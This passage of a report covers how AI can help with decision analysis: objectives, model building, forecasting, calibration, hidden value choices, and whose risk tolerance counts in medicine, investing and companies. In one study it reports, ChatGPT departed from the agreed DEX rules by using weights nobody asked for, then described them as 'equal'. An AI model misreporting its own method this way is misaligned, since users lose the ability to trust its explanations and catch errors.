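The defense energy sets scored far better on completeness, at 6 and 5.5. Simon and Siebert suggest this is because the experts' objectives came from public documents that the AI may also have seen. If so, a firm that has never published its aims should expect larger gaps.

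More elaborate prompting produced less redundant sets of objectives. For the cybersecurity and drug decisions, Simon and Siebert added advice on how to think of objectives and then an expert's critique of the first draft. Each set shrank to six objectives, and nonredundancy scores rose from 2 and 2.5 to 5. Completeness changed less, rising from 3 to 4 for cybersecurity and falling from 5 to 4.5 for drugs. The critique required someone who already knew what a good set looks like.

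GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that is several generations old, produced all the scored sets. Simon and Siebert ran some of the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 and found broadly similar results, except that Gemini wrote shorter lists. Those models are old too, and apparently no one has published a test of 2026 models on the nine properties. The scores are therefore a better guide to what a reviewer should check than to how often current models fail. The study also didn't score lists written by ordinary managers, who might have done worse.

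*Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the professional association that published the study, quotes the researchers as writing that AI "cannot yet distinguish what truly matters". This could refer to analysis or to values. Recognizing that response time matters because it affects safety takes analytical skill, and newer models may well be better at it. Whether a firm should care about its employees' families is a question of values, and a more capable model would still need the firm's answer.

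### A joint procedure, worked on an office tower

Simon and Siebert recommend a four-step procedure that combines AI with human work. The table applies it to an invented case in which a decision analyst helps the owner of a 40-story office tower choose evacuation measures.

| Step | What AI drafts | What the analyst corrects | What only the owner can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People and AI make separate lists | Occupant safety, evacuation time, clear alarms, access for disabled people, property damage, cost | Has the owner's team write their lists alone first, then challenges them to double the number | What the owner wants from the plan, which at first is occupant safety, low cost and few closures |
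| 2. Merge the lists | Nothing, since people do the merging | Removes duplicates and moves evacuation time and clear alarms to a list of means | Whether equal access matters for its own sake, and whether to drop any objective |
| 3. Refine the objectives | Plainer wording and a measure for each objective, such as days of closure per year | Groups similar objectives and removes trade-offs hidden in the wording | Whether the measures capture what the owner cares about |
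| 4. Check the whole set | Nothing in the original procedure, though AI could list the groups that the plan affects | Asks tenants and firefighters what is missing | Whether to add firefighters' safety, and whether to approve the final set |

People list their objectives before seeing the AI's suggestions so that the suggestions don't anchor them. Keeney (2012), in *Value-Focused Brainstorming*, similarly recommends that group members work alone before any discussion.

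Talking to an AI may also shift the priorities that people bring to the decision. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend an action or advocate any values. The others read a fixed AI-written text. Afterwards, those who had talked to an AI prioritized personal interests over social ones more than the readers did, by about 0.3 to 0.4 points on the questionnaire's scale. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. These were personal dilemmas, so a company's objectives might not shift in the same way. Still, it takes the owner little effort to write down objectives before talking to an AI and to confirm them on another day.

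At the second step, the analyst can sort most objectives by asking why each one matters. Access for disabled people is harder to sort. It might matter only because it reduces injuries, or the owner might want everyone to have the same chance of escape, even if another plan would prevent slightly more injuries overall. The workshop's report lists equality between disabled and able-bodied occupants under the means objective "minimize evacuation time", so anyone who used only the seven fundamental objectives would leave out this equality.

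Dropping an objective is also a choice about values. Simon and Siebert demonstrate their procedure on the defense energy decision, starting from a made-up human list that includes creating domestic energy jobs and reducing political friction. They drop both in the merge, because they keep unmatched objectives only if they judge them essential and nonredundant. An analyst might have good reasons for that judgment, but a defense minister might disagree, so the analyst should show the decision-maker which objectives were dropped and why.

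The wording chosen in the third step can introduce trade-offs. In the same demonstration, the AI changed "minimize energy consumption" to "minimize total energy use without reducing mission capability". On a literal reading, the new version rules out losing even a tiny amount of capability to save a huge amount of energy. Averill and colleagues warn against phrases like this, such as "reduce egress times while maintaining safety". They advise limiting each objective to a single concern and dealing with trade-offs separately. In the demonstration, the human reviewer simplified the objective to "maximize mission capability", since other objectives already covered the effects of energy use.

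Choosing a measure can set the risk tolerance by accident. Suppose the AI proposes to measure safety by the average number of deaths per decade. A 1% chance of 100 deaths then counts the same as one certain death, which makes the system risk-neutral about lives. The owner may consider the 1% chance of 100 deaths much worse. The measure should be the number of deaths, with the probabilities kept separate, so that the owner can apply their own risk tolerance later.

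The final set of objectives for the tower might contain occupants' safety, firefighters' safety, equal access, property damage, days of closure and cost. The workshop's experts would add stress and grief. The owner can leave those out but should know that the experts considered them fundamental.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that language models were useful for collecting and structuring criteria but occasionally inconsistent or wrong in carrying out the method, so building the rest of the decision model needs separate checks.

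### How a missing objective settles a trade-off

Suppose the tower's owner had accepted a set of objectives that left out firefighters' safety, as both AI-written evacuation sets did. The choice is between two plans, and the forecasts cover the life of the building.

| | Plan A: firefighters escort people who can't use the stairs | Plan B: protected elevators |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3 million | $5 million |
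| Injuries to occupants | 4 | 4 |
| Injuries to firefighters | 6 | 1 |

If the system includes only cost and occupants' injuries, it will recommend Plan A, which is cheaper and equally safe for occupants. Plan B would prevent five injuries to firefighters for an extra $2 million, or $400,000 each, which the owner might or might not consider worth paying. Leaving firefighters' injuries out of the objectives has the same effect as deciding that preventing them is worth nothing.

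The usual checks would not reveal the problem. An analyst could vary the weights on cost and occupants' safety, or try every risk tolerance from extreme caution to risk neutrality, and Plan A would still rank first because it is never worse on either listed objective. To the owner, the recommendation would seem not to depend on anyone's values.

Comparing the actual plans can reveal a missing objective. Bond and colleagues mention Keeney's suggestion of using the pros and cons of specific options to prompt further objectives. The analyst could ask the owner and the fire department for the best argument for Plan B. If someone answers that fewer firefighters would get hurt, and no objective in the set covers that, the set is incomplete. An AI system can help by drafting arguments for the option that lost, and the owner can then decide whether any of them includes something that should count.

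## Building the model and estimating the probabilities

Once the decision-maker has approved the objectives, someone has to list the options, work out what could happen under each and rank them. Analysts often draw the problem as a decision tree, in which choices and chance events branch until each path ends in an outcome. The calculation runs backward from the outcomes, taking the probability-weighted average of the utilities at each chance event and keeping the branch with the highest expected utility at each choice. An influence diagram shows the same problem more compactly, with a node for each choice, uncertain quantity and utility, and arrows to show what depends on what.

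### From criteria to a working model

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, three Slovenian decision analysts tested AI on every stage of DEX, a method that rates options in words such as "good" or "adequate". They took the role of an ordinary buyer looking for an electric car under €35,000. On June 6, 2025, they gave ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3 similar prompts. They relied on their own expert judgment and didn't repeat the prompts, so the test shows which errors can occur but not how often. Both models are also well behind today's best.

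A DEX model arranges the criteria in a hierarchy. For example, boot volume and legroom feed into a rating for cabin space, which feeds into practicality and eventually into the car's overall suitability. Each combined rating comes from a table of rules that contains the buyer's preferences and covers every combination of the ratings below it.

The chatbots did best at the start, when each produced a long, organized list of criteria in about a minute. The analysts thought this could save days or even weeks of work. The hierarchies of criteria were as good as those of the best university students. The chatbots also found real cars on sale and looked up their details, but the data was often old even when newer sources existed. In one list of five cars, four have a price after subsidy exactly €7,200 below the list price, so a single wrong subsidy figure would have shifted all four relative to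 the fifth. A designer should store a source and date with every number that AI collects.

ChatGPT's hierarchy had 20 junctions, so it needed 20 tables of rules. The rules ChatGPT suggested were complete and consistent, but they reflected preferences generalized from its training data, not the buyer's own. When it rated the cars, it used only three of the tables. It combined the rest with weights of 0.4 for cost, 0.4 for capability and 0.2 for responsibility, a category covering safety, technology and sustainability. Nobody had asked it to use weights, and it wrongly described them as "equal" in its explanation.

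Such a switch can remove a preference from the model. Suppose the buyer had set a rule that a car rated "poor" on responsibility can be at most "adequate" overall. ChatGPT scored "good" as 3 and "poor" as 1, so a car that was good on cost and capability but poor on responsibility would get 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. That rounds to 3, so the car would be rated "good" despite the buyer's rule.

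The analysts recommend using a language model for the criteria and the hierarchy, then moving to specialized software where the user sets the rules. Newer models may follow the agreed method more reliably, but rules stored in a file don't change from one prompt to the next.

### Letting AI write the code

In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 build prediction trees by writing and running Python code. A prediction tree sorts cases with a series of questions, such as whether a borrower's income is below a certain amount, and gives an estimate at the end of each path. It can supply a probability to a decision model but can't replace the model, because it contains no choices or utilities.

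GPT-5 built decision trees for 17 small datasets. For each one, it had up to 20 rounds of writing code and reading the results, without access to the test cases. Its trees beat those from a tuned version of CART, a standard algorithm, on all but one dataset, where they lost by 0.1%. Each tree took at most 10 minutes and $0.30 to build. More complex methods, which are hard for a person to interpret, still did better on most datasets.

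GPT-5's tree scored 0.717 on the German credit data from the scikit-learn tutorial. Tuned CART scored 0.700, and XGBoost, a complex method, scored 0.788. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score measures only how well a model ranks bad borrowers above good ones, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged but move many applicants across the bank's threshold of 1/6. A high score therefore doesn't show that the probabilities are fit for making decisions.

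A designer can test the code for a decision model against answers worked out by hand. For the firm's project in the first section, the code should return a certainty equivalent of about $18,000 when ρ is $200,000, and close to $30,000 when ρ is very large. With the exponential form, adding $10,000 to every outcome should raise the certainty equivalent by exactly $10,000. If the same AI writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both, so a person should work out at least a few of the answers.

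AI can also work directly from an influence diagram. In *UtilityMax Prompting*, Marom (2026) objects that an instruction such as "maximise profit subject to a medium level of risk" leaves the language model to interpret "medium". Marom instead defines each uncertain quantity in the prompt, gives a formula for utility, and asks the model to estimate each quantity for every candidate answer and choose the answer with the highest expected utility. In a test on film recommendations for 20 users, this improved precision over plain-language prompts on all three models tried (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

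The formula makes the trade-off visible, but the decision-maker still has to choose the formula. Suppose option A has a 90% chance of meeting one goal and a 40% chance of meeting another, while option B's chances are 60% and 65%. Adding the probabilities puts A first, by 1.30 to 1.25, but multiplying them puts B first, by 0.39 to 0.36. A sum lets strength on one goal make up for weakness on another, while a product is high only when both probabilities are high. To choose between them, the decision-maker can answer a question Marom suggests: would an option that failed completely on one condition but did well on all the others still be in contention?

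### How good AI forecasters are

The most direct comparison with skilled humans comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20.03 points. Because the scale is logarithmic, a 20-point gap on yes/no questions means the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what actually happened, while a 0.26-point gap means they gave about 0.25% less.

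Individual professionals took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots together. Combining more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, so a designer shouldn't assume that averaging every available model will improve a forecast.

A second benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the AI systems are compared with a fixed baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same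 weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because the professionals answered the same questions as the bots in the same season.

On September 5, 2026, AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Together, these results put the best AI forecasters about level with the best humans on public questions that resolve within months.

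Much of AI's advantage is in gathering evidence. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a Telling the Future essay whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Amharic election results from Ethiopia for one question and Vatican newsletters for another. The essay also warns that AI forecasters, like people, are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability.

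Human and AI forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, which works badly when the past is a poor guide. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives AI progress as an example. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at only 5%, and AI then solved one. A firm entering a market without precedent is likely to have similar difficulty.

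### Forecasting what a choice would cause

A decision model requires estimates of what would happen if the decision-maker chose each option, which is harder to forecast than whether an event will happen. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows how the two kinds of forecast can differ. The company asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused disaster costing more than $1 billion, first supposing that US legislators paused the training of the most advanced AI before the end of 2026, and then supposing that they did not. The answers were about 62% with a pause and 8% without one.

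Claude forecast that disaster would be almost eight times as likely if a pause occurred. But it had put the chance of a pause at 1.5% and reasoned that only a severe shock could bring one about, and that the same shock would probably involve the damage. Its forecast may be accurate for worlds in which a pause occurs, but it doesn't show what a pause would cause. A firm could similarly mistake correlation for causation if it used past sales to estimate the effect of price cuts, when it had usually cut prices because demand was already falling.

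FutureSearch tries to avoid this by telling its forecaster to imagine advising the decision-maker in person and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. It limits the method to cases where a specific person is deciding soon, has supplied the context and can't easily reverse the choice. The company bases its confidence on the reasoning it has seen and gives no accuracy scores for causal forecasts.

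There is little independent evidence on how well AI answers conditional questions. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts interviewed for the article thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is now testing causal forecasts on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

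A designer can ask the AI why its forecasts for two options differ. If part of the answer is about how someone came to choose an option rather than what the option does, the designer needs to redo the forecasts before adding them to the model.

### Calibration and how to check it

Suppose a factory's system predicts machine breakdowns, and the manager considers a missed breakdown five times as bad as a needless inspection. The manager should order an inspection when the probability is above 1/6, or about 17%. The designer compares the system's past forecasts with what happened:

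| Stated probability | Forecasts | Breakdowns | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The system is well calibrated except in the first row, where it recommends no inspection because its 10% estimate is below the threshold, although the actual rate of 20% is above it. If a needless inspection counts as one unit of loss and a missed breakdown as five, the 40 missed breakdowns add up to 200 units, while inspecting all 200 machines would have added up to 160. Skipping inspection at a true rate of 20% would suit only a manager who considered a miss no more than four times as bad as a false alarm, so poor calibration has in effect lowered the error-cost ratio from five to at most four, though nobody chose to change it.

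A summary score can hide this. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) defines the Brier score as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and the factory's forecasts average 0.191. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) splits the score into calibration and refinement, which reflects how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration error contributes only 0.006 of the factory's score, so correcting it would barely improve the score, but it would cut the total cost of errors from 290 units to 250.

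Calibration alone isn't enough. Breakdowns followed 100 of the 350 forecasts, so a system that always forecast 29% would be almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the manager decide which machine to inspect.

To check calibration locally, a designer needs forecasts for the organization's own cases, preferably from a later period than the data used to build the system. If a language model makes the forecasts, the events should also be more recent than its training data, which may otherwise include the outcomes. The designer then groups the forecasts as in the table and examines the groups near the decision threshold most closely.

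Small groups of forecasts are weak evidence about calibration. If the first row had contained 20 forecasts and four breakdowns, a well-calibrated system would still have produced a result at least that bad about 13% of the time. Some outcomes are also never recorded. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can check calibration directly only for those it accepted. The designer should repeat the check whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of case changes.

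### Value choices inside technical work

A perfectly calibrated forecast can still predict the wrong thing. Marom advises replacing vague aims with observable events, because a language model can estimate these more consistently. One of the examples turns "the candidate is a good fit for the role" into the candidate finishing probation and still being employed after six months. Suppose a firm has two applicants and accurate forecasts for both:

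| Outcome predicted | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Still employed after six months | 90% | 80% |
| Still employed after three years | 45% | 60% |
| Meets the sales target in the first year | 50% | 70% |

A system ranks A first if it predicts six-month employment, and B first if it predicts either of the other outcomes. The firm cannot learn from an accuracy test which outcome it should care about. The first two rows differ only in their time horizon, which a programmer might set at six months simply because the firm has more data for it.

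The discount rate, which reduces the value of later costs and benefits, can be just as decisive. Suppose safety work on the office tower would cost $2 million and save $150,000 a year for 30 years. The savings are worth about $2.9 million today at a 3% discount rate, which justifies the work, but only about $1.9 million at 7%, which doesn't. The choice of rate depends partly on the owner's borrowing costs, which are a fact, and partly on how much to care about injuries 20 years from now, which is a value judgment. Some analysts also raise the discount rate for risky projects. If the system then applies a risk-averse utility function, it counts the owner's caution twice.

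Another choice is the training loss, the measure of error that a model is trained to minimize. Suppose a repair has a 60% chance of costing nothing and a 40% chance of costing $100,000. A model trained to minimize squared error will tend to predict the average, $40,000, while one trained to minimize absolute error will tend to predict the median, which is zero.

For yes/no predictions, programmers sometimes make missed cases count five times as much in training, which multiplies the model's predicted odds by about five. If the system then applies a threshold of 1/6, which already treats a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm, it will act on any true probability above 1/26, or about 4%, as though a miss were 25 times as bad. The ratio should go in either the training or the threshold, not both, and putting it in the threshold lets the decision-maker see and change it.

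The more cautious the decision-maker, the more leaving out an unlikely disaster can distort the model's advice. Suppose the firm's project has a 50% chance of gaining $100,000, a 49% chance of losing $40,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million. Without the last branch, the model reverts to the even gamble in the first section. For a risk-neutral owner, the omission raises the project's value from $20,400 to $30,000, and the advice is to accept either way. For an owner with ρ = $200,000, it raises the certainty equivalent from about −$174,000 to +$18,000, which changes the advice from reject to accept.

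### Can an analyst supply only the facts?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that these choices are unavoidable. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner thought we should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

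Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable each hypothesis is without accepting or rejecting it, and let whoever has to act judge how serious an error would be. He added that one hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and errors may be more serious in some than in others, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all.

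Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that stating a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey held that someone can have a degree of confidence in something without accepting a further claim about that confidence.

The last step of the German credit system supports Jeffrey's view. The model can report an applicant's probability of default, and the bank can apply its 5-to-1 cost ratio afterward. The bank can then change the ratio without rebuilding the model. DEX-style labels lose this advantage, because a system that reports only "high risk" already has a threshold for high risk built in.

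Rudner's point applies earlier in the process. Before the credit model can produce an estimate, somebody has to define a bad borrower, decide which records to trust and stop looking for better models. The software has to use some definition and some data, however unsure the programmer is about them. An analyst could follow Jeffrey further by giving each plausible model a probability and averaging their forecasts, but somebody still has to decide which models to include.

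These earlier choices don't always affect the decision. Suppose two defensible models put an applicant's chance of default at 12% and 20%. A bank that considers a bad loan less than four times as costly as a lost customer should approve the applicant on either forecast, and one that considers it more than about 7.3 times as costly should refuse on either. But if the bank considers a bad loan five times as costly, the decision depends on which model it uses, so it should see both forecasts. Jeffrey's separation of facts from values is therefore a good design goal, as long as the designer also looks for cases where it fails.

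The decision-maker can settle many of the hidden choices if the designer puts them as ordinary questions:

| Hidden choice | A question for the decision-maker |
|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | If these forecasts disagree about who is best, which one should count? |
| Time horizon | Would you accept a worse first year for a better third year? |
| Discount rate | How large a benefit in ten years would justify spending $1,000 today? |
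| Training loss | Is an estimate that is too low worse than one that is too high by the same amount? |
| Outcomes left out | Which of these unlikely outcomes would change your mind if it were possible? |
| Labels | At what probability would you call this risk high? |

A real system also involves hundreds of smaller choices, such as how to fill gaps in the data, and no decision-maker could answer a question about each. Because AI costs only $0.30 a tree, a designer can have it rebuild the prediction model under many alternative assumptions and rerun the ranking each time. The designer can then ask the decision-maker about only the choices that change which option comes first.

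## Finding out whose risk tolerance counts

These questions go to the decision-maker, but the person using a decision support system often isn't the one who suffers if the choice turns out badly. When a doctor prescribes a drug, for example, the patient has the side effects. If the designer asks only the user how much risk to accept, the system will apply the user's risk tolerance to someone else's losses. So before asking anyone about risk tolerance, the designer should find out who bears the risk and who has the authority to accept it.

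| Who uses the system | Who bears most of the risk | Who can accept that risk |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor | The patient | The patient, or someone deciding on the patient's behalf |
| A financial adviser | The investor | The investor, though the law limits what the adviser may recommend |
| A manager | The company's owners, and to some extent its staff and lenders | The board |
| An official | Members of the public | The legislature, or a body it has authorized |

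### A doctor and a patient

Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, can cause blood clots that lead to a stroke. Anticoagulant drugs prevent many of these strokes but make serious bleeding more likely. Suppose that each year, among 100 similar patients, a drug prevents two major strokes and causes four major bleeds. A patient should take it if they consider a stroke more than twice as bad as a bleed, so the right choice depends on the patient's preferences.

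Patients can answer the question directly. *Low bleeding acceptance is associated with increased death risk* followed 173 patients at a Polish clinic. Doctors asked each patient for the largest number of major bleeds, from 0 to 12, they would accept to prevent one major stroke. Someone who answers "one" should refuse the drug in the example, and someone who answers "five" should take it. Patients who accepted few bleeds were more likely to die. That is a good reason to check that they understand what a stroke can do, but it doesn't show that their preferences were mistaken, since frailer patients may have more reason to fear bleeding.

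Doctors can't assume that their patients weigh risks the way they do. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* found that 152 patients and 164 physicians weighed the outcomes of treatment differently. On average, the patients considered a disabling stroke 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull. An older study plan, *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*, cites surveys in which 56% to 85% of patients were not receiving the anticoagulant warfarin, most often because clinicians thought the patient had a high risk of bleeding. Some of those clinicians may have estimated the risk correctly, while others may have been more afraid of causing a bleed than of failing to prevent a stroke.

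*How do patients make decisions in the context of a multidisciplinary team*, a study of four head and neck cancer centers in England, points out that the best treatment depends on how much a patient values tumor control, speech, swallowing and appearance. Suppose surgery offers an average of five years of life without normal speech, and radiotherapy offers four years with it. A system that ranks treatments by length of life will put surgery first for every patient. But a patient who cares only about the averages should prefer radiotherapy if they value a year without normal speech at less than 80% of a year with it.

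IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked the cancer treatments it recommended by length of life, not quality of life, according to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*. In *Computer knows best?*, the bioethicist McDougall (2019) used Watson to argue that medicine needs "value-flexible" AI, which responds to each patient's values and treatment goals. In the example, such a system would let the patient say how much normal speech matters to them and show at what point that changes the ranking. If surgery carried a 5% chance of death within a month, the system would also need the patient's attitude to risk.

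Watson only gave advice, which doctors and patients could reject, but patients can't correct for a ranking by length of life unless someone tells them that the system ranks treatments that way. *Owning Decisions* explains that a system can get every fact right and still distort a person's decision by valuing those facts differently than the person does. Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, advises hospitals to compare the values built into a tool with those of the patients and families it affects.

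It's still unclear whether AI makes it easier for doctors and patients to decide together. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes a systematic review whose 39 publications included trials, study plans and conceptual papers, so the reviewers couldn't calculate an overall effect.

### What US rules require of medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. Under its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued on January 29, 2026, software for health professionals is not regulated as a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, support the professional's judgment without replacing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.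 Software that advises patients directly still counts as a device. So does software for urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time for that review.

Software that gives a single specific recommendation normally fails the third criterion, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. The law firm Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't define how a developer should determine whether only one option is clinically appropriate.

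The four criteria don't require software to consider patient preferences, and one of FDA's examples shows why that matters. The software uses a patient's history, the duration of symptoms and the clinical findings to assign each patient with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. Two patients who match on all of these might still disagree about whether possible relief is worth the risks of surgery. Another of FDA's examples, a treatment planner for cognitive impairment, does use patient preferences.

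A developer could test whether only one option is appropriate by varying the preferences. In the anticoagulant example, the advice changes when the acceptable number of bleeds per stroke passes two. Real patients may answer above or below two, so the software should present both options.

### Predicting what an incapacitated patient would want

About a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lack the capacity to decide when they face a key medical decision, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). A surrogate, often a relative, then tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. In studies using hypothetical treatments, surrogates misjudged the patient's preference in about a third of cases.

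In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed software that would predict a patient's preference from surveys of similar people. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more personal version that uses a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records.

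The first working predictor, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025), is simpler. Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They built three models, using demographic data, information likely to be in health records, and richer personal data respectively. All three predicted the answer better than the participants' partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

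Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a family may think that letting someone die who wanted resuscitation is three times as bad as resuscitating someone who would have refused. They should then withhold resuscitation only if the probability of refusal is above 75%. Using a predictor therefore requires a judgment about how much worse one mistake is than the other, which the patient can no longer give.

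How much that ratio matters depends on the predictor's role. Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered. The prediction could inform a discussion, apply unless the surrogate objects, or apply unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. In the last role, whoever sets the software's threshold will decide many cases.

Funer and Hempeler also object that even an accurate prediction is not a choice. They argue that an advance directive, a document in which people state what treatment they want if they lose capacity, is an act of self-determination and should therefore take priority over a prediction. They want developers to put more effort into helping people write these directives.

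*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a personalized predictor fails whether or not the patient left relevant evidence. If the patient's messages contain a clear statement about treatment, the family can read it. Training a model on the messages removes their context, such as whether the patient was joking. If there is no relevant statement, the model relies on patterns from other people while still sounding like the patient. Marchegiani proposes software that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their date and source.

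Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that critics should compare a preference predictor with today's unreliable surrogates, not with certainty. The predictor is meant to inform surrogates in most cases, and it could also help patients who have nobody to speak for them. It might justify a prediction by citing an old email in which the patient described a life they wouldn't want. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet completed and tested a detailed prototype.

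Marchegiani's argument doesn't cover patients whose records contain many weak hints but no clear statement. A model might combine those hints better than an exhausted relative could, but the Swiss study didn't test a language model trained on personal messages. Until someone tests one, showing the family the original statements seems safer, because they can see how much evidence there is. Earp and colleagues also discuss a suggestion by two of their critics that the predictor draft an advance directive while the person can still correct and approve it. This would avoid much of the dispute, because the person's approval would turn the prediction into their own choice.

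### An adviser and an investor

The losses a client is willing to take can differ from the losses they can afford. Suppose a client has $100,000, needs $80,000 of it in two years to buy a home, and says that large losses don't bother them. A fund that could fall by 40% matches this attitude, but such a fall would leave them $20,000 short. Another client has $2 million and won't need the money for 30 years. They could afford a 40% fall, but would panic and sell after one.

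This is why investment rules treat willingness and capacity separately. Willingness is an attitude, while capacity depends on income, savings, debts and when the client needs the money, so an adviser can't infer one from the other. Under MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, a firm giving personal advice must ask about the client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses, and its recommendation must fit both. The firm must also ask about the client's knowledge and experience, since someone who doesn't understand a product can't meaningfully accept its risks.

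Automated advisers usually collect this information through an online questionnaire. Questions about income, savings and the date of a planned purchase measure capacity. To measure willingness, advisers may ask what clients would do if their investments fell by 20%, or which of several ranges of gains and losses they would prefer. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, advises firms in its guidelines to look for inconsistent answers and not to rely too heavily on clients' self-assessments. Using an automated system doesn't reduce the firm's legal responsibility for the advice.

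The software can undo the separation between willingness and capacity when it combines the answers. Suppose it scores the first client 9 out of 10 for willingness and 2 for capacity. The average is 5.5, which might lead to a "balanced" portfolio that could fall by 25%. That would leave the client with $75,000, still too little for the home. If the software used the lower score instead, high willingness could never make up for low capacity. A reviewer can test how the software combines the scores by entering extreme answers to one set of questions and checking whether they raise the recommended risk above what the other set allows.

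The EU rules don't say which portfolio should follow from which answers, so two firms could give the same client different advice and both comply. Under these rules, measuring a client's capacity for loss also involves a choice about risk. Suppose a portfolio has a 2% chance of losing more than $20,000 before the client buys a home. Whether the client can afford that portfolio depends on what chance of being unable to buy the home they will accept.

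### A manager and a company

Suppose a company has 20 divisions, and each manager can take on a project with an even chance of gaining the company $100,000 or losing it $40,000. The manager gets a $10,000 bonus if the project succeeds but misses a promotion worth $25,000 to them if it fails. On average the manager loses $7,500 by accepting, so even a risk-neutral manager should refuse.

If all 20 managers refuse, the company gains nothing. If all 20 accept and the projects are independent, it gains $600,000 on average, with about a 2% chance of losing money overall. Most owners would want the company to accept. They profit on average from any project of this kind with a chance of success above 29%, but the managers need a chance above 71%.

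A designer who asked these managers about their risk tolerance would partly be measuring their fear of missing a promotion. Incentives can also encourage managers to take too much risk. If success earned a bonus and failure carried no penalty, a manager could gain from accepting a project with only a 10% chance of success, even though the company would lose $26,000 on average.

Setting the risk tolerance is the board's job, and many companies do it in a statement of risk appetite, which describes the amount and kinds of risk they are willing to take. A risk tolerance, ρ, of $1 million would match Howard's one-sixth ratio for a company with $6 million of equity. If the board chose that figure, the exponential formula would value each project at about $27,600 and all 20 at about $551,000.

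The board could still make a mistake by dividing its tolerance among the divisions. With a share of $50,000 each, every division should decline its project, like the firm with that ρ in the first section. When the projects are independent, the exponential formula adds up their values, so each division should use the company's full $1 million.

This no longer works if the projects succeed or fail together, perhaps because they all depend on the same economy. Taking all 20 would then give the company an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $800,000, which is worth about −$166,000 at the same ρ. The company would do best to take seven, which together are worth about $94,000. No division can work this out from its own forecast, so someone at the head office has to compare the projects.

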